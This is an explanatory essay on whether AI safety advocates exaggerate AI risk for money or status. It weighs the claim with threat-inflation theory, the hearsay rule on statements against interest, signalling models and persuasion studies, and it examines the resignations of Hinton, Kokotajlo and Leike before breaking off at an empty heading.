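# AI safety advocates who call for restraint on the people who pay them, and what this shows about their motives

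## The charge that AI warnings serve the people who make them

AI safety advocates warn that advanced AI systems could do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, and they call for restraint. Restraint here means any limit on AI development, from disclosure rules to a halt, usually by law or treaty, in the development of more capable systems. Some advocates work for the companies that build these systems, or did until recently, and others work for nonprofits funded by grants and donations. Critics suspect that advocates exaggerate the danger because the warnings bring them money. Defenders answer that many advocates argue against the interests of whoever pays them, which they would be unlikely to do if they were after money.

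The dispute intensified in the autumn of 2026. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that in July nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to regulate the technology. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, but added that current models pose no such threat. Soon afterwards Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, called for a slower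 pace of AI development.

Within about a week, critics had answered that the warnings served business interests. The socialist magazine Jacobin published Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) on the same day that the news site Zeteo published Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026). Andrew Ng, who helped found the research group Google Brain, spoke of a "wave of PR". Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* describes a debate in which only two opinions were getting through: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that anyone who says so is doing marketing for the AI companies.

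### Threat inflation and its explanations

Scholars of national security have a name for what the critics allege. Threat inflation is the presentation of a danger as greater or more urgent than the evidence supports. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked how the Bush administration had persuaded most Americans that only a preventive war could deal with Iraq. He counted four things as inflation, as opposed to ordinary caution:

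- claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
- a steady run of worst-case claims on matters that have little to do with one another;
- a double standard in weighing evidence that favours the worst case;
- circular reasoning, as when officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

In his judgement, the administration's case met all four. He argued that top officials knew which policy they wanted and picked assessments for their political use. He did not blame the intelligence agencies.

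In *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a volume of essays on Iraq and the war on terrorism, Thrall and Cramer (2009) use a shorter definition: an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They concede that several of their contributors find the definition imperfect.

The comparison with a disinterested analyst makes these definitions hard to apply to AI. In the Iraq case, Kaufmann says, information that refuted nearly all the claims was available before the war, both inside and outside the government. No one has comparable information about machines that do not exist yet. Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10 percent, Ng calls it "much more science fiction than science", and Big Technology calls it completely unquantifiable. A run of worst-case claims, a double standard or a circular argument is easier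 to check for, because the reader doesn't need to know the true probability.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, applied the term "technopanic" to AI two years before the present quarrel. They grant that algorithmic systems can pose real threats, but object to the rhetoric. Their warning signs include talk of end times, repeated allusions to *The Terminator*, and failure to mention the drawbacks of the measures a writer proposes. Most of these signs concern style, and could also appear in a true warning.

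Thrall and Cramer sort explanations of threat inflation into four types, only one of which has much to do with money.

Realists argue that leaders prepare for the worst because they cannot know a rival's intentions, and that what looks like threat inflation is often a sensible guess that turned out wrong. This account would also fit an AI researcher who cannot rule out catastrophe and says so in good faith.

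Psychologists study how people interpret ambiguous facts to fit their expectations and hold on to beliefs after the evidence has changed. Some of these errors are motivated, meaning they protect a person's ego or justify an earlier decision. Motivated bias helps explain how leaders who look self-serving can sincerely believe they are acting for the nation or the cause.

Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape politics, trace the sense of threat to identity and culture. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* explains the fear of AI in a similar way. It argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations others cannot understand, so successfully that the men now seem to believe it.

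In domestic-politics explanations, elites may have institutional, electoral, bureaucratic, personal or material incentives to promote a threat. Material incentives are money or its equivalent (salary, shares, grants, company revenue). Anyone who says that advocates inflate AI danger for gain is claiming that material incentives explain the warnings better than honest uncertainty, bias or shared belief does.

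*Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter on American defence politics from the libertarian Cato Institute, makes the most developed case among these works that self-interest drives warnings. It argues that most citizens would gain too little from learning about a distant threat to make the effort worthwhile. The few who profit from a policy against the threat gather the information, hire the experts and tell everyone else what to fear. The cost of the policy is spread thinly across the public, so hardly anyone organises against it. When a threat fades, the groups that depend on fighting it may even warn more loudly.

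The chapter makes three qualifications that bear on AI. First, threat inflation need not involve lying. Someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, using true stories from the Rockies, misleads without lying. Second, it can be hard to tell inflation from prudent warning when warning is the speaker's job. Third, people often act against their financial interests for moral or religious reasons, although the chapter argues that money still produces general tendencies in politics.

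### Three versions of the charge

Critics of AI safety advocates tell three stories about where the money comes from.

The first is that warnings of danger sell the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar stock market listings must seem to own the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could wipe out humanity.

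The second is that warnings of danger lead to rules that shut out rivals. The investor Steve Eisman told CNBC that the AI companies have no lasting advantage over competitors and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

The third version of the charge is that warnings of danger keep nonprofits funded. Ryan Calo, a law professor, came close to making it in Undark in 2023, when he predicted that action against extinction risk would amount to white papers, workshops and donations to labs "willing to speak the language of longtermism", the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

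Calo mainly criticised the companies, for whom such donations would be a cheap substitute for fixing present harms. The third version of the charge is about the recipients of the donations, and it matches the Cato chapter's general account of organisations that depend on fighting a threat for their living. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' leading examples of extreme rhetoric include Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the heads of two other nonprofits, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

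The sales version of the charge does not require anyone to be insincere. Serazio says the doomsday talk is part of the sell "intentional or not", and he allows that the risks may be real. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, go further and argue that even protesters with nothing to sell strengthen the companies' story when they treat AI as a single, nearly autonomous force. On this reading, the charge is about how warnings help the companies, and people's reasons for giving them hardly matter. Other critics, such as the investor Michael Burry, do question motives. Burry called the push to slow down "self-serving" and combined the sales charge with the one about rivals, saying the companies want to look powerful to investors while Chinese and open-source developers lose time. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, which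 reports his view, calls it an allegation and notes that Anthropic has warned about catastrophe for years. Burry also counted OpenAI's decision to delay its stock market listing as a sign of self-interest, while Serazio finds the motive in the listings themselves. The charge is hard to disprove if both listing and delaying count as evidence for it.

Critics also disagree about whether AI companies want regulation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic since 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they were meant to restrain. Freedom Bunker, a site that sides with him, also reports Anthropic's reply that laws it supported exempt smaller developers. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues instead that executives talked up extinction in 2023 to draw European lawmakers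 away from discrimination and deepfakes. He adds that the European Commission's president took up the theme that September and later pushed to water down much of the AI Act. He shows that these events happened in that order, but not that the talk caused the retreat. Eisman and Kayser-Bril can both be right only if the companies want some rules and fear others.

### Who pays the advocates

In this section, an advocate's payer is whoever supplies their income, shares or grants. AI companies pay their researchers a salary and usually give them shares. Large donors, such as foundations and rich individuals, give nonprofits grants, often for a fixed term, after which the nonprofit has to ask again. Small donors give to groups they agree with and can stop at any time.

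The pressure on an advocate depends on whether a company or a donor pays them. An AI company sells AI, so an employee who asks for restraint may be asking for something that costs the company money. A donor to an AI safety group most likely fears AI already, and a public warning is what the donor paid for. The distinction is less clear when a donor's own fortune consists of shares in AI companies, or when money from an AI company is given away. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that Coxon pledged in November to give the value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations.

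An employee's salary stops when she leaves, but what happens to her shares depends on how long she has stayed. A company promises her a number of shares, which become her own, or vest, only after a set time in the job. Suppose a researcher is promised 4,800 shares over four years, with a quarter vesting after twelve months and the rest in equal monthly portions, a common arrangement in American technology firms. If she leaves in month eleven, she gets none. If she leaves after thirty months, she keeps 3,000 and loses the claim to the other 1,800. Terms differ between firms. At Anthropic, an employee has to stay six months for stock to vest, by Coxon's account in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

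Shares can therefore matter to the argument in two ways. A person who leaves gives up her unvested shares, and the sum depends heavily on the date. She keeps her vested shares, and their value still moves with the company's. If her warning leads to restraint and investors mark the company down, she loses along with them. The losses can be large even without a new law. According to The Standard, Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing in November and $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, a fall of about 13 percent on every share.

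### The against-interest argument

A statement against interest is one that would hurt the speaker, or whoever pays the speaker, if people believed it or acted on it. Defenders of AI safety advocates say that these people argue against those who pay them, so they are not inflating their warnings for gain. This is the against-interest argument. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* makes it in everyday terms, saying that whenever someone gives up real money to say that AI is frightening, the warning becomes a little harder to dismiss. The article adds, without giving a count, that most people who left earlier cashed out their stock first. Big Technology argues from the company's side that pauses and slowdowns would hurt the labs so badly that the warnings are the reverse of good marketing.

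Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. **Cost.** The speaker gave something up. This needs a real loss, one that the speaker could have avoided and did not expect to recover in some other form.
2. **Harm.** The payer would lose if people acted on the warning. This needs the restraint in question to take more from the payer than a reputation for dangerous power brings in.
3. **Motive.** A person seeking gain would not do this. This needs the act to be much less likely from someone after money than from someone who is sincerely afraid.
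4. **Scope.** The speakers are typical. This needs the people who paid a price to resemble the advocates who paid none.
5. **Accuracy.** Warnings not made for gain are not inflated. This needs the other sources of inflation, such as worst-case planning, bias and shared belief, to be absent or weak.

Cost, harm and motive together support the conclusion that particular people did not speak for money. Scope extends that conclusion to advocates in general. Accuracy is needed to move from a conclusion about motives to one about the size of the danger, and a reader can accept the rest without it. Marcus (2026) takes roughly this position on Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He defends Coxon against attacks on his character and values his report of what people inside the companies think, but rejects the extinction forecast as fantasy. In 2023, Calo thought that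 most of the scientists and executives who had signed a public statement on extinction risk were genuinely concerned, but that the risk was low.

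## How much a statement against interest proves

Courts faced a version of the against-interest argument long before anyone made it about AI. When a witness repeats what somebody else said outside the courtroom, and one side wants the jury to take the remark as true, lawyers call it hearsay. Judges normally keep hearsay out because the person who made the remark was not under oath and the other side cannot question them. Courts came to make an exception for remarks that damaged the speaker. The committee that drafted *Rule 804* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which applies in American federal trials, cited an English case from 1808.

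### The legal rule

Under Rule 804(b)(3), a judge may admit a statement against interest if the speaker is unavailable, for example because they have died, are too ill to testify, or refuse to. The statement must also have been so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. If it is offered in a criminal case as a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution, corroborating circumstances must also clearly indicate that it is trustworthy.

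The rule covers only statements against the speaker's own interest, so it would exclude an employee whose words could hurt only her employer, though defenders of AI safety advocates often point to how a warning would hurt the company. The statement also has to be against her interest when she makes it. A researcher who sold all her shares last year and calls the company dangerous today no longer has that money at stake.

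The drafting committee justified the exception on the ground that people do not make statements that damage them "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true". A treatise that New Jersey Courts quote goes further, claiming that no one would knowingly say something self-damaging unless it were true. The US Supreme Court was more cautious, describing only what people tend to do and what they believe. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that reasonable people, even those who are not especially honest, "tend not to" incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying.

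When a court admits a remark, the jury may hear it but still decides whether to believe it. The drafting committee preferred testimony on the witness stand to hearsay, and preferred hearsay of this quality only to losing the evidence altogether. A researcher who has resigned and is giving interviews is available to testify, so a court would want her on the stand, where the other side could question her.

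Even when a statement could send the speaker to prison, a judge in a criminal case must still check for corroboration. A December 2024 amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence, which North Dakota copied into its own rules in March 2026, settled what judges must consider. According to the committee note in *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, they must weigh the statement's timing and spontaneity, the speaker's likely motives, and any independent evidence for or against it. Some courts had previously refused to consider independent evidence.

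The rule's history also bears on advocates who gave up no money but were mocked for their warnings. The version the Supreme Court sent to Congress covered statements likely to make the speaker an object of hatred, ridicule or disgrace, and its drafters thought this motive as strong as a financial one. A House committee struck those words because it thought such statements weren't reliable enough. The Senate committee accepted the deletion, although it noted considerable support for admitting such statements. Under the current federal rule, the risk of hatred, ridicule or disgrace is therefore not enough by itself.

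*Williamson* shows how a self-damaging statement can mislead. Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted that he was transporting it and said it belonged to a man named Williamson. When Harris refused to testify, the trial judge let a federal agent repeat the whole account to the jury. An appeals court upheld Williamson's conviction, but the Supreme Court set aside that judgment and sent the case back, holding that courts must decide separately whether each remark was against the speaker's interest. Admitting that he knew about the drugs hurt Harris, but naming someone more important may have helped him, since minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," Justice O'Connor wrote, especially truth that persuades because it is self-incriminating. Harris admitted a few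 hours later that part of his first account was false.

Suppose a resigning researcher says that she gave up her unvested shares and that AI has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone. Losing the shares is evidence that she felt strongly enough to leave. It is much weaker evidence for the 30 percent figure, because she would have lost the same shares had she said 3 percent or 60. Her loss therefore does little to show whether she is inflating the threat.

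A sincere speaker can also be wrong. According to the introductory note to the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), testimony depends on perception, memory and narration. The harm a remark could do its speaker is mainly a safeguard against lying. It may also make people check their facts first, but it cannot help them perceive something that has not happened. A researcher can perceive how her company tests its models, but not what AI will do in 2030.

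### Cheap talk and biased advisers

Economists and political scientists have modelled when a listener should believe a speaker with a stake in the outcome, and their models show which features of a warning carry information. The simplest case is cheap talk, where sending a message has no direct effect on either side's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several ranges her information falls into.

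Suppose an engineer knows the chance of an accident and wants slightly more caution than the minister she advises. If the minister took her figures at face value, she would raise them slightly. He knows this and discounts them, so precise figures become useless. She can still usefully tell him that the risk is "low" or "high", because calling a low risk high would bring more caution than even she wants. Under Crawford and Sobel's assumptions, the messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

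Listeners can also learn from an adviser whose preferences they do not share, if they know which way she leans. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, took this point from a 1985 model by the political scientist Calvert. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's could not. Calvert's own summary instead emphasises that a rational decision maker will sometimes seek out advice that supports her existing leaning. Both can be true, and a later model that builds on his lets us calculate why.

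In Letterie and Swank (1997), *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, a policy maker must decide whether to go ahead with a project. The adviser knows the project's value, which is the same for everyone, but the policy maker does not. The adviser also gets a private benefit if the project goes ahead, and everyone knows how large it is. She recommends the project whenever its value plus her private benefit is above zero. Suppose the value is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +10. The model's formulas then give the following illustrative figures.

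| Adviser's private benefit | Estimated value after "go ahead" | Estimated value after "stop" | How often she says "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −5 | 50% |
| 6 | +2 | −8 | 20% |
| 9 | +0.5 | −9.5 | 5% |

An adviser with a private benefit of 6 says "stop" only if the value lies between −10 and −6, so the listener's best estimate falls to −8. She says "go ahead" at any value from −6 to +10, which raises the estimate only to +2. A larger private benefit makes her approval weaker evidence and her opposition stronger evidence. Malis (2023) calls a heavily biased adviser "only asymmetrically informative", since a leader has to ignore her whenever her advice fits her bias.

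The last column shows why such an adviser is still a poor choice overall. The adviser with a private benefit of 9 says "stop" one time in twenty, and the rest of the time the listener learns almost nothing. In Letterie and Swank's model, the policy maker does best with an adviser whose leaning matches her own.

If the project is building more powerful AI without new limits, an employee with a large shareholding is like the adviser with a high private benefit, so her call for a halt should count for a lot. An organisation that donors fund to warn about AI has the opposite bias. Like the "go ahead" in the table, its warnings are weak evidence, though not worthless. If it announced that the danger had been overstated, that should count for a lot.

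The model assumes that the adviser knows the project's true value and that she benefits only through the decision itself. Both assumptions fit AI badly. AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, and an adviser who also gains from being known as the person who said "stop" might say it when the value is −2.

Insiders have the advantage of usually knowing more than outsiders. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) analyses a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. A somewhat biased expert can be so valuable that the leader drops the aligned adviser to keep the expert truthful. If the expert's bias grows further, the leader eventually replaces the expert.

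### Acts that cost something

If a warning would hurt the speaker only when people act on it, she loses nothing simply by giving it. If she resigns, she loses her salary whether or not anyone listens. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) connects the two cases by adding a penalty for faking messages to Crawford and Sobel's model. As that penalty shrinks, the results approach those of pure cheap talk, in which messages carry no direct penalty. By the same reasoning, a researcher who forfeits a month's pay has given listeners little more than her word.

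A statement's high cost does not by itself prove the speaker's motives. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied why employers might pay educated workers more even if their education taught them nothing useful. In his example, less skilled workers produce 1 and more skilled workers produce 2. Education of amount *y* costs the less skilled *y* and the more skilled *y*/2, because skilled people find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

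If the required amount is 1.5, a skilled worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which beats the 1 she would get without studying. A less productive worker would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he doesn't study. Education separates the two groups for any requirement between 1 and 2. If studying were equally hard for both groups, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

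A costly signal, then, is an act that is a smaller sacrifice for a sincere person than for a pretender. Both lose the same amount by forfeiting a million dollars, so the difference has to come from something other than money. Spence allowed for this by counting psychic costs as well. Someone who believes her work could help kill everyone suffers by staying, and because leaving relieves that suffering, she gives up less on balance than someone who cares mainly about money.

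Spence added in a footnote that education may bring other returns, such as status, and that these belong on the benefit side. If the same education also brings admiration worth 0.6, a less productive worker who studies gets 2 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1. That is more than the 1 he gets without studying, so he studies too, and employers can no longer tell the groups apart. Public resignations can fail as signals in the same way. To judge what a resignation proves, an observer has to count what the person received afterwards, including attention, invitations and new jobs, as well as what she gave up.

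### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an act is under one explanation than under another. An observer multiplies the odds between the two explanations before the act by this ratio to get the odds afterwards. If the act is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the act, however dramatic, should not change the observer's mind.

In a hypothetical AI company, a third of the researchers are sincerely afraid of AI, a third mainly want money and a third mainly want status. The chance that a researcher resigns publicly and forfeits shares is 2 percent in the first group, 0.2 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

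| Motive | Share of researchers | Chance of resigning and forfeiting shares | Share of those who resign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere fear | 33.3% | 2% | 62.5% |
| Gain | 33.3% | 0.2% | 6.25% |
| Status | 33.3% | 1% | 31.25% |

Each figure in the last column is one chance divided by the total of the three. For example, 2 / 3.2 is 62.5 percent. The likelihood ratio between sincerity and gain is 10, so a resignation nearly rules out gain. The ratio between sincerity and status is only 2. The probability that the researcher wants status falls only from 33.3 to 31.25 percent, because the probability that the gain explanation lost went to sincerity. A resignation is therefore weak evidence against a critic who says that advocates are rewarded with status.

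The answer also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Suppose a suspicious critic thinks that 80 percent of researchers want money, 10 percent want status and 10 percent are sincere. After the same resignation, the critic should put the chance that the researcher is sincere at about 43 percent, that they want money at 35 percent and that they want status at 22 percent. That is a large change, but money is still quite possible as the motive. A critic and a defender can therefore both reason correctly from the same resignation and still disagree about the person.

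The 0.2 percent figure for gain-seekers depends on how much the researcher stands to lose. Suppose she had already sold most of her shares, so that gain-seekers would do the same thing 1.6 percent of the time. Starting again from equal thirds, the result is 43, 35 and 22 percent, the same as the suspicious critic's. The results match because making the act eight times as likely among gain-seekers has the same effect as assuming there are eight times as many of them relative to the other groups.

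The three motives are simplifications. People mix them, and may also leave because of a grudge, exhaustion or a better offer. Allowing for these other reasons makes sincerity less likely, unless people with those reasons would be very unlikely to resign publicly and at a financial loss.

Even if we were certain that a researcher was sincere, we would need a separate likelihood ratio to judge how dangerous AI is. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, describe a source that leans towards one answer and sometimes gives that answer wrongly. When it gives the opposite answer, the listener "learns the state with certainty", because the model does not allow errors against the source's leaning. If it did, the opposite answer would still be strong evidence, but not proof.

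AI researchers can be wrong in a direction that goes against their financial interest, since a person with shares in an AI company may still be too frightened of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that insiders have a 50 percent chance of speaking out if the danger is grave and a 25 percent chance if it isn't. An observer who put the chance of grave danger at 10 percent should then raise it to about 18 percent after hearing them. To improve on that estimate, the observer needs to know how often such people are alarmed by things that turn out to be harmless, which she can't learn from the size of their sacrifice.

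### What one resignation says about everyone else

The calculation so far concerns the person who resigned. Defenders often want to conclude something about advocates in general, but a single case is poor evidence for that, because even rare behavior is likely to turn up somewhere in a large group.

Suppose that an AI company has 5,000 employees and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of resigning in protest, for whatever reason. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one protest resignation is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3 percent. If each employee's chance were 1 percent, the chance of at least one would be practically 100 percent. Since both workforces would almost certainly produce at least one case, a single case can hardly help an observer tell which of the two a company has.

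The same holds if the resignation is certainly sincere. If only 250 people in a company of 5,000 are sincerely afraid, and each has the 2 percent chance of resigning used above, the chance of at least one sincere resignation is again over 99 percent, even if everyone else is there for the money.

The number of people who resign in protest is much more informative than whether anyone does. With 5,000 employees and a protest resignation rate of 0.1 percent, the expected number is five, and the chance of seeing exactly one is only about 3 percent. An observer who knew the number could estimate the rate, but she would need to allow for employees influencing one another. If friends leave together, five resignations may reflect one decision.

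Treating staying as evidence of greed would be just as wrong. In the illustrative company, 98 percent of sincere researchers stay, compared with 99.8 percent of gain-seekers and 99 percent of status-seekers. These rates are almost equal, so after learning that someone stayed, the chance that they belong to any given group is still about a third.

The public also does not see a random sample of speakers. Letterie and Swank found that a policy maker who has to win over a sceptical parliament has reason to pick an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's than to her own. A campaign for restraint has a similar reason to put forward former employees of AI companies, since a doubtful audience will find them hardest to dismiss. Even without any deception, the best-known advocates will tend to be those who made the most impressive sacrifices, so the publicity they get is a bad guide to how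 common they are in the movement.

### How audiences respond

Ordinary audiences give extra weight to statements against interest. The classic laboratory test is Walster, Aronson and Abrahams's *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Participants read the views of either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts and prosecutors should have. The criminal persuaded few people when he argued for less power, which would have suited him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

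In *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Eagly, Wood and Chaiken gave people a political speech in favour of protecting the environment, along with information about the speaker or his audience that made this position seem either predictable or surprising. When it was surprising, participants thought the speaker less biased and moved further towards his view. The researchers' explanation was that people discount a message if the speaker's background or a wish to please the audience would account for it, and otherwise conclude that he must have been convinced by the facts.

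Adam Berinsky found a similar pattern in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), a set of survey experiments on the false rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would set up "death panels" to decide which patients deserved treatment. Corrections worked best when they came from a Republican politician, whose party opposed the law and benefited from the rumour.

Surprising endorsements also have more influence in real elections, though the effects are small. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used surveys from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns that asked people which newspaper they read and whom they planned to vote for. Readers became more likely to support a candidate after their newspaper endorsed him, but an endorsement had less influence when the paper leaned toward the candidate's party than when it was neutral or leaned the other way. The Brown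 Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008) reports that, in an early version of the study, predictable endorsements changed voter preference by less than 1 percent and surprising ones by up to 3 percent.

These studies measure how far people were persuaded, not whether the surprising speakers were right. In the 1966 experiment, the researchers invented the criminal's views, and participants had no way to check why he held them. Because speaking against one's apparent interest persuades people so well, insincere speakers also have a reason to do it, as O'Connor's remark about mixing falsehood with truth implies.

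People may also rely too heavily on the speaker's trustworthiness. Montanari and Nunnari paid 201 Americans to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, after consulting one of two experts with opposite biases. In one version, 80 percent of the balls were blue and the expert who leaned towards red was more reliable. The best strategy was still to consult the expert who leaned towards blue, because blue was so likely, but participants did so in only 24 percent of decisions. They chose that expert equally often when 60 percent of the balls were blue and the more reliable expert was the better choice. They went by who was more trustworthy and gave too little weight to how probable each colour was before they heard from an expert. An audience that treats a resignation in the same way would accept the researcher's forecast because she is credible, without asking how likely such a catastrophe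 seemed before she spoke.

None of these experiments involved AI, and they are hard to apply to it. Participants knew what to expect a criminal or a Republican politician to say, but people disagree about what to expect from an AI company's employees. Someone who thinks a warning of extinction would damage the company will be surprised to hear one from an employee and give it extra weight, while someone who agrees with Serazio that such warnings are a sales pitch will find it predictable and discount it, however much the employee gave up.

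## Researchers who resigned to warn, and what it cost them

When a researcher resigns to warn about AI, headlines tend to say that she gave up her shares, which can mean very different things. She suffers a loss if money or shares she already owned are gone for good. She risks a loss if she puts them in danger, even if she ends up keeping them. She forgoes a gain if she passes up something she would have received by staying, such as next year's salary or unvested shares. Nearly everyone who resigns forgoes a gain, including people who leave for better pay elsewhere.

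Judging a person's motive requires knowing what she expected to lose when she acted. If she believed she had a 50% chance of losing $1 million, she accepted an expected loss of $500,000, and her choice is just as informative if she later keeps the money. Judging her motive also requires comparing that loss with her wealth and what her next job pays.

### Retiring from Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, left Google in May 2023 after about ten years there. He was 75 and told interviewers that it was time to retire. Google had bought his small company for $44 million in 2013, so he hardly depended on his salary, which he would soon have stopped drawing anyway.

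The New York Times, which first reported his resignation, suggested that Hinton had left Google to criticise it. He corrected this on Twitter the same day, writing that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which had "acted very responsibly". He told the newspaper that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. He had not signed earlier open letters because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

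Hinton's departure is weak evidence of his motives because he gave up little by leaving. That doesn't suggest he was profiteering, since a wealthy man at the end of his career also has little to gain from exaggerating. His defenders can make that argument without claiming that he sacrificed anything. His silence before he left suggests that some researchers who stay are more worried than they sound.

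### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that its leaders would behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work). According to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026), he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement so that he could still criticise the company.

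Kelsey Piper described these agreements in Vox that May. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity.

The exit papers made an employee's ownership of her vested shares conditional again. OpenAI was also a private company, so former employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Documents that Piper published a few days later indicated that the company could exclude them from a sale. Employees therefore had reason to fear the company even after they left.

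Kokotajlo's stake was worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times. On the online forum LessWrong, he estimated that it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth and wrote of it as something he had already given up.

The day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he had not known about the equity clause and was embarrassed by it. Within a week, the company said it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the agreement was mutual. Kokotajlo appears to have kept his shares.

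Kokotajlo therefore risked losing his shares but kept them. He had no way of knowing that OpenAI would never carry out its threat, although a critic could argue that the risk was never large, since by Altman's account the company had not carried it out against anybody. Even at a one-in-four chance of losing the shares, refusing to sign would have cost him $425,000 in expectation, and he seems to have thought the loss much more likely than that.

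The threat was also tied directly to speech. Kokotajlo had already decided to leave, so he would lose his salary and unvested shares whether he signed or not. By refusing, he gained only the freedom to criticise OpenAI. Someone who wanted money would find that freedom nearly worthless, so his refusal can serve as a costly signal that he wanted to warn people. It doesn't rule out a grudge or a wish for attention, though he could not have known in April that his refusal would become famous.

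Kokotajlo later started a research group that forecasts how AI might develop, and helped organise an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff raise concerns.

### Leaving for a rival

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future AI systems smarter than people, left the company in mid-May 2024. He wrote that safety culture and processes had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. He urged OpenAI to put safety first. Hinton had praised Google when he left, and Kokotajlo had spoken mostly about what he feared OpenAI's leaders would do, but Leike described what he had seen in his own job, which OpenAI's records could confirm or refute.

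Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic to do similar work before the end of the month. He gave up any OpenAI shares that had not vested, but companies competing for researchers normally offer shares of their own, and neither grant is public. He may also have risked losing his vested shares, as Kokotajlo did. He published his criticism a day before Altman promised not to take back vested shares, so his were in danger if he had not signed the exit papers, or had signed them and spoken anyway.

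Leike may even have gained financially. Early in 2024 investors valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion and Anthropic at roughly $18 billion. By late November 2026 OpenAI's value had grown about fifteenfold, to about $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic's about seventyfold, to about $1.3 trillion. Individual shares rose by less because both companies issued new ones. Leike could not have foreseen any of this, and it is no evidence that he left for money. But it means observers can't treat the OpenAI shares he gave up as a net loss.

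Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Benjamin Mann, one of them, later said they had felt safety was not OpenAI's top priority. Before Anthropic's listing, the seven founders pledged to give 80 percent of their shares to charity, and Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) values the shares at more than $100 billion. The founders gave up good jobs and took a real risk, and they became extremely rich. People who leave an employer over safety can profit from it, particularly if they keep building AI.

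### A farewell letter from Anthropic

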